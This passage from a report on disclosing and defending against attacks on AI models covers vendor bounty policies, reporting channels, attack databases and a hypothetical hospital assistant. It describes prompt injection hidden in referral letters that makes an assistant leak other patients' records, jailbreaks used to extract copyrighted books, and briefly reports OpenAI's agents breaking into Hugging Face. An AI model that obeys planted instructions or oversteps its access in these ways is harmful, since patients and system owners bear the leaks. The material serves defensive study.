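This flaw was much easier to deal with than memorisation because it depended on an optional feature of the interface. Anthropic had not offered that feature, so it was never vulnerable. OpenAI and Google limited how customers could use the feature, without retraining a model. Their changes made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible.

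The researchers also had unusually good access to the vendors. Most worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they would have had little trouble finding someone to talk to at either company. A student who made the same discovery might have filled in a web form and never reached a person.

### The same wait without a fix

A more recent case went less well. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to make four commercial models reproduce copyrighted books. In each model's most successful run on the first Harry Potter novel, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the book almost word for word, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. Most attempts on other books recovered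 10% or less.

They told all four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface, though it may well have done so only because the model was old. On 9 December, when the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

| | ChatGPT's training data | Part of a model | Books |
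|---|---|---|---|
| Companies told | OpenAI | All services known to be vulnerable, and some others | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI |
| Date of report | 30 August 2023 | December 2023 | 9 September 2025 |
| Publication | 28 November 2023 | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| Situation after the wait | ChatGPT refused the known prompt | Google and OpenAI had made the attack more expensive | The method still worked on some systems |

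The researchers published anyway, to show that safeguards against such leaks were still unreliable. Their results are also relevant to lawsuits about whether models contain copies of the books they were trained on. Publication probably did little harm, because there are easier ways to get the text of Harry Potter. The decision to publish would have been much harder if the models had revealed medical records.

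### Deadlines and zero notification

Ahmed and colleagues followed the practice of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software. Under its 2021 policy, the team normally publishes after 90 days even if the supplier has no fix. If the supplier fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits up to 30 more days so that users can install the update. CERT/CC usually waits 45 days. A deadline gives the supplier time to fix a flaw and stops it from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

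Researchers studying attacks on machine learning tended to publish them without first warning anyone who developed or used the algorithm, a norm that Spring and colleagues call "zero notification". Most people in software security prefer coordinated disclosure, though some defend zero notification.

Publishing without first notifying anyone made sense for much of the early research. There is no vendor to notify about a weakness in a general training method such as gradient descent. Many attacks targeted models on the researchers' own computers, so publishing them put nobody in immediate danger. Other researchers also needed the details to test proposed defences, and secrecy would have left people relying on defences that didn't work.

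The case for coordinated disclosure is stronger when the target is a product that people use. OpenAI could change ChatGPT, and the people whose phone numbers it revealed could not protect themselves. If the researchers had published on 31 July 2023, anyone could have copied the attack until OpenAI blocked it.

In 2020, Spring and colleagues were almost certain that the norms of coordinated disclosure and zero notification would conflict. They imagined researchers discovering a flaw, posting it online and getting a CVE ID for it overnight, without the makers of a widely used product hearing about it. They did not predict how people would resolve the conflict. Since then, the researchers behind several prominent attacks on commercial models have notified vendors, which suggests that coordinated disclosure has become more common. Zero notification also continues. Longpre and colleagues found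 that people still post many jailbreaks on social media.

### When a wait helps

If a vendor needs 60 days to block an attack, publishing immediately gives everyone a working attack for those 60 days, whereas with a 90-day wait the attack stops working before the finder publishes it. If the vendor can't block the attack at all, the wait only delays the same exposure, and in the meantime the vendor's customers don't know about a risk they might have chosen to avoid.

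Spring and colleagues point out that when a flaw has no fix, defenders can still decide whether the system is worth the risk. They need to know about the flaw to do that. The lack of a fix therefore weakens the case for waiting more than the case for disclosure.

Few attacks on models fit either extreme. OpenAI couldn't quickly remove the memorised text from GPT-3.5, but it could block the known prompt. A vendor might also watch for an attack, ban the accounts that use it, or withdraw the model. A finder could reasonably ask what the vendor plans to do during the 90 days, and shorten the wait if it plans to do nothing. For an attack that could cause extreme harm, such as a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, delaying disclosure may be worthwhile even without a fix.

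### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined the vulnerability-reporting policies of 264 vendors up to August 2025, choosing the vendors from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research company. They found that 96 vendors (36%) had no channel for receiving reports and 21 (8%) offered only a contact address. Another 16% had a policy but did not pay for reports, and 40% ran a bug bounty. AI vulnerabilities were mentioned by 48 vendors (18%).

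Their best-known figures are the shares of vendors that accept each kind of attack, but those shares count only vendors that mentioned the attack.

| Attack | Policies that mention it | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |

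Three vendors accepted reports of jailbreaks, which is 27% of the 11 that mentioned them but only about 1% of all 264. The 80% for adversarial examples is based on five policies, so one vendor could have changed it by 20 percentage points. Vendors may also accept reports of attacks that their policies never mention. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but patched a flaw that let attackers run code through prompt injection.

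Vendors were more open to reports when their policies described flaws by what the attacker gains. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data put it in scope. Someone who finds an attack like the one on ChatGPT would therefore do better to report it as a leak of personal data than as a jailbreak, even if the method involves jailbreaking.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

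- Proactive vendors (46, or 17%) explain which AI reports they want. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, actively encourage such reports. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI to their ordinary policies, and eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, direct AI problems to a separate channel that does not pay.
- Silent vendors (115, or 44%) have a way to report flaws but have not updated their policies for AI. Of these, 49 use an outside bounty platform, which may offer AI categories in its form even though the vendor has not said whether it accepts them.
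- Restrictive vendors (103, or 39%) either have no channel or reject AI reports.

"Restrictive" is a slightly misleading name for the last group, because 96 of its 103 members are vendors without a reporting channel. Some may be young companies that have not created one yet. Only seven explicitly refused AI reports, and one of those called its refusal temporary.

### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

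Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI argued more generally that model safety problems do not fit well in a bug bounty because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

Other vendors gave similar reasons for excluding jailbreaks and other AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of a security impact, and seven considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Five excluded results that the finder could not reproduce reliably, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

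The point about the user's own session is fair when someone tricks a chatbot into writing a rude poem. It applies less well to the attack on ChatGPT, which also took place in the attacker's own session but revealed other people's contact details. Vendors could assess reports by who is harmed, whatever the method. Poor reproducibility also seems a weak reason to reject a report outright, since a finder can state how often an attack works in 100 attempts.

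A better argument is that jailbreaks are hard to fix. Paying a bounty for every jailbreak could be expensive, since people can produce new ones faster than a developer can retrain a model. A developer can instead pay only for the most serious kind, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a new safeguard. These are rare enough to be worth paying for, and the company learns more about its defences from one than from a single bad answer.

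### Payment and permission to publish

Piao and colleagues found 33 bug bounties with public terms that paid for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for ordinary ones. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst ordinary flaw.

The largest companies handled reports quite differently in 2025. Microsoft had published a separate severity scale for AI flaws and revised its AI terms more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to adjust rewards. Google had accepted reports of model extraction since 2023. According to Longpre and colleagues, it later divided prompt attacks into four categories and accepted three for its bounty, but sent reports of prohibited content elsewhere. OpenAI paid for conventional security flaws but sent problems with its models' behaviour to an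 unpaid channel. Companies change these terms often, so a finder should check them again before starting work.

The forms for Anthropic's and Google's programs and for OpenAI's security bounty all allowed for public disclosure, but OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content did not. A program that allows publication may still ask the finder to wait for a fix or for the company's consent. In the larger sample, only about half of the policies had rules on disclosure (56% of those that mentioned AI and 50% of the others), so many finders have to negotiate the terms.

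Some bounty programs forbid publication. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards, but participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Piao and colleagues counted ten private programs whose terms only invited researchers can see, so outsiders cannot tell how common such agreements are.

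Confidentiality is easy to justify for biological misuse, and the finder gets paid for work that might otherwise earn nothing. But an agreement that covers all findings may prevent the finder from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. It also makes a CVE record unlikely, so the public has to rely on the company to announce that anyone found a flaw.

### Legal protection for finders

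A researcher who tests a commercial model without permission may be breaking the vendor's terms of service. The vendor could close the account or, in a worse case, sue the researcher or accuse them of breaking an anti-hacking law such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In a "safe harbour" clause, a vendor promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules.

Piao and colleagues found such clauses in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not, or about 54 of the 264 vendors (one in five). Other clauses can leave a finder less certain. More than a third of the policies required compliance with the law, but in the policies that did not mention AI, three quarters of these requirements named no particular law.

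In March 2024 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies for a legal safe harbour for good-faith research on safety as well as security, and for an assurance that the companies would not suspend accounts for such research. Including safety matters because many safe harbours cover only flaws within a program's scope, so someone who tests a chatbot for jailbreaks may have no protection if the policy excludes jailbreaks. Account suspension is probably the more common problem, since a company can close an account automatically and the researcher may lose access in the middle of a study.

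Vendors have reason to be careful, because a researcher looking for a universal jailbreak sends much the same messages as a criminal, and a criminal can easily claim to be doing research. Account bans are part of the defence, as they were for ChatGPT agent, and a vendor that promised never to ban anyone who claimed good faith would lose much of that protection. In an extraction attack, the researcher may also end up holding strangers' personal data, and the vendor cannot waive those people's rights.

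Advance permission solves several of these problems. OpenAI knew who Carlini and colleagues were, what they would extract and that they would delete it afterwards. In return, it got some control over what they published. A vendor could offer the same arrangement to strangers by registering researchers and exempting their accounts from automatic bans, while still monitoring their use of the model. But if the vendor alone decides whom to register, it can turn away the researchers most likely to embarrass it. The signatories of the open letter therefore suggested that companies let independent reviewers choose who gets access, or at least let researchers appeal account suspensions.

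## How defenders learn of attacks that have no CVE record

A finder and a vendor can settle a report privately, but the people at risk are often customers who took no part. For example, a hospital might buy an assistant from a software supplier to summarise patient records, read referral letters from outside doctors and draft replies. The supplier built the assistant on a language model that a third company, the developer, runs on its own servers. Somebody might then discover that hidden instructions in a referral letter can make the assistant put another patient's details into its reply. If no CNA assigns the flaw a CVE ID, the hospital could still hear of it in several ways, but most are slower or less complete than an ordinary security advisory.

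### Why a scanner finds nothing

The hospital's scanner only looks up recorded flaws, so it can't find this one. At most, it can detect the supplier's program, because the model is on someone else's servers, where the developer can change it without telling anyone. Even if the flaw had a CVE ID, its record might lack useful version details, because NIST now analyses fewer CVE records.

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes a separate database for flaws in AI systems, with its own IDs, 15 fields per entry and severity scores that analysts would revise as a model changes. Defenders could look up flaws there, but a scanner would still have to identify which model the assistant uses.

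Other tools attack a model instead of looking it up. One is garak, an open-source program maintained by NVIDIA, which sends a model a library of known attacks and checks the answers. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes similar scenarios for prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that MITRE plans to release. The hospital could use such tools to find a weakness that has no record anywhere, if somebody has already added that kind of attack to the tool.

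A test that fails to reproduce an attack is weak evidence that a model resists it, because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack works on 5% of attempts, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A defender would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. It therefore helps if the original report includes a success rate, as Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends.

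### An inventory of models

News of an attack usually names a model, while the hospital knows its assistant by the supplier's brand name. Before it can use the news, the hospital needs a list of its AI products that gives, for each one:

- the model, its version and its developer
- any earlier model from which someone fine-tuned it
- the route by which the product reaches it, such as the developer's own service, a cloud company or a local copy
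- the data it can read and the actions it can take

The last item has nothing to do with the model's origin, but it largely determines how much harm an attack could do.

A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components. Fazelnia and colleagues extend the idea to AI, adding the model's architecture, the sources of its training data and any foundation model it is built on. Their worked example suggests that such a list is hard to complete. It covers an attack on services that Google and Amazon offered in 2017, but it lists Facebook as the model's creator and gives one architecture for both services. Customers of a hosted model usually can't check such details, so the hospital should ask the supplier for them in the contract, along with notice whenever the model changes.

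Developers have the same problem with the reports they receive. They told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the user's location and how the user reached the model. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. The hospital will probably receive equally vague news, but if it has a good inventory, it can at least ask its supplier a precise question.

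### Papers, posts and notices

Research papers tend to give the fullest account of an attack, including how often it worked and which defences failed. But researchers mostly test well-known chatbots and open models, and seldom a product made for hospitals. A paper may also appear 90 days or more after the discovery if the researchers gave vendors time to respond. A small security team can't read thousands of papers to find the few that apply to its assistant.

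Social media is much faster, but nobody checks the posts. In an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Longpre describes the current process as a stopgap. People either email a flaw privately to the developer, who may never mention it again, or publicise it online to shame the company. A defender such as a hospital hears nothing about the privately reported flaw and learns of the publicised one at the same time as attackers do.

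The supplier could write the most useful notice, because it knows what the assistant can read and do. But the developer has to tell the supplier first, and either company may decide that customers needn't know. Users of ChatGPT agent didn't learn of the flaws CAISI found until eight weeks after the product's launch, although OpenAI had fixed them within a day of the report. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive.

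CERT/CC is more independent. It accepts reports from anyone about any company's product, and security tools can read the notes it publishes. It published its note on the two 2025 jailbreaks 50 days after first telling vendors. The note gave no model versions and didn't list the products that other companies had built on the affected models, so the hospital would have had to work out for itself whether its assistant was affected.

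### Public collections of attacks and incidents

Several organisations maintain public collections of attacks, flaws or incidents. The hospital could search these three without joining anything:

| Collection | Main contributors | Subject of an entry | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, partner companies and outside submitters | An attacker's method, or a case in which someone used it | 170 techniques and 57 case studies, August 2026 |
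| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Volunteers | A flaw in a model, dataset or system | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports, March 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Members of the public, mostly using news stories | Harm or near-harm involving AI | 1,366 incidents, March 2026 |

ATLAS is a catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. The table's figures for ATLAS come from EC-Council, a company that trains security staff. EC-Council also counted 16 tactics (attackers' broad aims) and 35 mitigations. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies in September 2025, so MITRE has since added about two a month. The techniques MITRE added that autumn included taking data from the databases an assistant consults and sending data out through the assistant's tools. Together, these two techniques are a fair general description of the attack on the hospital.

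Cunningham and Dotter write that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has produced a first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident. HCA Healthcare, which runs hospitals in the United States, was among the companies that contributed. Users can filter the techniques by maturity, which separates those that researchers have only shown to be feasible from those that attackers have used. This would help the hospital decide which defences to build first, but because each technique applies to a whole class of systems, the hospital still has to test its own assistant to find out whether it is vulnerable.

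The size of such a collection is a poor measure of how common attacks are. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis that counted 500 attacks in a dataset attributed to ATLAS, which is hard to reconcile with ATLAS's 57 case studies. They also point out that many attacks go unreported or are discovered only after deployment.

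AVID comes closest to a CVE list for models, since each entry has an ID and a short description. Krawczyk and colleagues found that all 40 vulnerabilities on its public site dated from 2022 and 2023. Of the ten reports, which describe concrete cases, five dated from 2022, three from 2023 and two from 2025. One of the 2025 reports concerns a model that judged the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country, a bias somebody had pointed out on Twitter in March 2022. A three-year delay would make AVID nearly useless to the hospital as a warning service. The database also covers ethics and ordinary performance problems as well as security, so only some of its few entries concern attacks.

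The AI Incident Database is much larger, with 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents. An entry normally gives the date, the system, the organisation that used it and the people harmed. There are also optional fields for classifying the technical cause and the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors often leave them empty. The hospital might learn that another hospital's assistant had leaked records, but not how the leak happened. It would also learn of the leak only after someone, usually a journalist, had made it public.

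### Closed sharing groups

Organisations may describe an attack more frankly to a closed group than in public. In October 2024, MITRE launched such a group for AI incidents with more than 15 companies, including HCA Healthcare (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit an incident. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership, and members receive anonymised data on incidents in working systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the part of MITRE that ran the project, based the reports on STIX 2.1, a standard format that security products already use to exchange threat information. The reports can cover the affected parts of the system, its users, the attacker and how the victim noticed the attack.

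Anonymity encourages victims to report, but it removes information that other members could use. If MITRE hides the victim by leaving out the product, another member, such as a hospital, can't tell whether it uses that product. Small organisations may also find it hard to take part. MITRE's incident form has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, which is a lot for a hospital to fill in during an attack.

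Hospitals already exchange warnings about ordinary cyberattacks through Health-ISAC, a membership body for the health sector. MITRE's 2024 list of partners included FS-ISAC, the equivalent body for banks, but not Health-ISAC. A sector group could be a good channel for the hospital because its members buy many of the same products. It could warn of an attack on a clinical assistant only if a member had noticed one.

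The developers have their own arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. A jailbreak that transfers between models seems an obvious thing to share, and the agreement could save the person who finds one from reporting it to every member. But the Forum does not publish what members exchange, which may partly explain why Longpre and colleagues found little evidence of sharing between competitors.

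The hospital can't join the Forum, and its supplier probably can't either. Both benefit if a competitor tells the developer about an attack and the developer blocks it. If the developer can't block it, the Forum's members know about the risk but the hospital doesn't.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a newer group, may eventually reach more defenders. NVIDIA and its partners announced it about a week after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. Channel Insider's *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* reports that the alliance has since proposed a framework for handling such incidents. Because the framework is only a proposal, it does not yet give a defender such as a hospital a place to look up attacks.

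### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

Someone who finds a vulnerability has to choose among many reporting channels or submit the same report several times. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. They then built FLARE-AI, a website that prepares one report for several recipients.

They found that three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, nine provided for public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The systems had between 7 and 53 fields each. The table compares FLARE-AI with six of the systems.

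| Form | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Coordination with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security bounty | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

The survey makes the existing arrangements look slightly better than they are. One of the 12 it covers is an OECD framework that the public can't yet use, although some governments use it to exchange information. Two others belong to OpenAI. The finders Longpre and colleagues spoke to often didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms existed, and even fewer of the AI researchers among them knew about CERT/CC. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or planned to, information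 the recipients considered essential for deciding what to handle first.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing such material is illegal in many countries, so a "yes" to the last question ends the form and directs the finder to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow. The finder must complete six fields and can complete up to about thirty, a compromise between finders, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted detail.

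The website then produces a file that software can read and suggests developers, coordinators and databases that might need it. The finder can download the file and send it himself, or choose recipients and have FLARE-AI send it. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy by default. This protects finders and avoids creating a list of unrepaired flaws that someone could steal, but it leaves the hospital with no FLARE-AI database to search.

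The paper's sample report describes the attack Carlini and colleagues used to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models. The question about harm is marked "yes", although the researchers had OpenAI's permission and deleted the weights. The question is evidently difficult even for experts, and the coordination bodies had complained that the term "real-world" was ambiguous. The report also names only OpenAI's system and lists only OpenAI and a general flaw database as recipients, although Google had to change its interface because of the same attack. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based largely on which systems the finder names, so a finder who has tested one product may still warn only one company.

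CERT/CC, an experienced coordinator, could fill that gap. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for handling reports. CERT/CC's analysts would review a report, look for other vendors with the same weakness and, if warranted, arrange disclosure. They could also assign a CVE ID or publish a vulnerability note. This is probably the most useful part of the design for the hospital, because the other recipients have no particular reason to tell it anything.

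Longpre and colleagues worked with CERT/CC, MITRE, Hugging Face, the AI Incident Database, the OECD and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They report that several of these have committed to connect to FLARE-AI. Most of the connections were not yet working at the launch on 1 July 2026, when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, called the website a demo that delivered reports only to "a few organizations", which they did not name. They have not published how many reports it has carried. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

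Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, reports two doubts from Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence. Such a system could receive a flood of trivial reports, and it needs the backing of organisations that people trust. The first problem could get worse if one click sends a poor report to ten recipients instead of one. A bill that three members of the US House of Representatives introduced in June 2026 might help with the second by requiring NIST to set standards for reporting AI flaws and to maintain a central database of them. That would give the hospital a public place to look, but NIST still cannot analyse everything in the database it already runs.

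### The EU's reporting duty

All of these channels depend on somebody choosing to report. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of hardware and software products, makes some reports compulsory. It entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, including those in products they were already selling. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

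A manufacturer that learns of such a vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available, so the deadline might never arrive for a model flaw that nobody can mitigate. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves, so a hospital in the EU should hear from its supplier directly.

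Whether the duty applies to an attack on a model depends on the product, the flaw and the evidence:

| Condition | Attack on the hospital's assistant | Ordinary chatbot jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The Act covers the product | Probably, if the supplier sells it as software | Doubtful if the chatbot is only a website |
| The flaw is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit | Yes | Arguably |
| Reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor exploited it without the system owner's permission | Only after a real attack | Rarely clear |

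The Act's definition of a vulnerability is broad and has no exception for imperfect detectors, so a jailbreak could qualify more easily than under the CVE rules. But the Act does not mention jailbreaks, and someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own account has permission to use the system, though not in that way. A prompt injection that a criminal uses to steal patients' data is a much clearer case. If a researcher only demonstrates the same attack, the supplier has no duty to report it, however dangerous it is.

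The Act also excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device rules. An assistant that only drafts letters is probably not a medical device, but one that recommends treatment may be. Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. That duty applies once harm has occurred, so here too other hospitals would get a warning only after the first patients had suffered.

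### The hospital's own logs

If the hospital keeps suitable logs, it may be the first to see an attack that nobody has reported. For each request, the hospital should log the documents the assistant read, the patient records it fetched, the tools it used, the text it produced and, where possible, the model version. These logs contain medical data, so the hospital has to restrict access to them and delete them after a set time.

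In ordinary security, defenders compare their logs with indicators of compromise, such as the fingerprint of a known malicious file. A fingerprint matches only an exact copy, but an attacker can reword a prompt injection in many ways. Krawczyk and colleagues therefore discuss methods that measure how similar a new input is to known attacks. These could catch a reworded attack, but they would also flag some harmless inputs. Suppose an AI assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, one of which is an attack, and the detector catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. Staff would have to examine about 50 false alarms a day to find that one attack, and the detector would miss it about one day in ten.

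It is often easier to look for the result of an attack. The assistant should not need to fetch one patient's record while answering a letter about another, so the hospital can set an alert for when this happens. The alert works however the attacker worded the instructions, even if the attack has never appeared in a paper or database. It would miss an attack that stayed within one patient's record, such as one that changed a dose in a summary.

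After an alert, staff may want another AI model to help them read the logs. Channel Insider reports that Hugging Face's security team used an open model to detect and stop the July attack. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that closed AI had blocked essential forensic work. NVIDIA has an interest in open models, but the problem is plausible, because a model that refuses requests about attacks may also refuse to help a defender analyze one. A hospital could prepare by testing an open model on its own computers, which would also keep patients' data in the building.

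The hospital should then tell its supplier and CERT/CC, with the patients' details removed. If it tells only the supplier, other hospitals with the same assistant depend on the supplier to warn them.

### Protection without a fix

Once the hospital knows of the attack, it may find that neither the supplier nor the developer can prevent it. The most reliable way to reduce the harm is then to limit what the assistant is allowed to do. The Copilot attack of 2025 required a product that could read private data, take in an outsider's text and send information out. The hospital's assistant can do all three, and the attack fails if the hospital removes any one of them.

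Suppose the assistant can search 400,000 patient records. If the hospital's software instead gives it only the record of the patient named in the letter, hidden instructions can't expose the others, even if the model obeys them completely. The sender may already know much of what is in that patient's record. The software that controls access to the records has to enforce this limit, because an attacker could override an instruction telling the model not to open other records.

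The hospital can also stop the assistant from sending letters and have a clinician approve each draft. This should catch a reply that contains a stranger's diagnosis, but people who approve a hundred correct drafts in a row tend to stop reading them carefully. Approval therefore works better alongside the limit on records than in place of it.

The hospital can use filters to remove invisible characters from incoming letters and to check outgoing ones for other patients' names and numbers. The outgoing check is more dependable because the hospital knows which identifiers to look for, but it will miss a patient whom the assistant describes without naming. Fazelnia and colleagues suggest comparable limits for models that reveal whether someone's data was in the training set, such as returning only the most likely answers or rounding the model's confidence scores. These limits make the model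 somewhat less useful, since a doctor may want the exact score.

If these measures aren't enough, the hospital can withdraw the assistant entirely or just stop using it on letters from outside, which carry the attack. With the second option, staff would read referral letters themselves but could still use the assistant to summarise notes by the hospital's own doctors. Reading the letters would take time away from patients, so a hospital that can safely limit the assistant's access to a single record might reasonably keep the feature running. Otherwise it should probably switch the feature off, because it has a legal duty to keep records confidential and patients expect it to.

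Moving to another company's model would be less certain to fix the problem, because many attacks also work on other models. Before the hospital switches the feature back on with either a new or a repaired model, it should repeat the original attack and several variations, trying each far more than 20 times.
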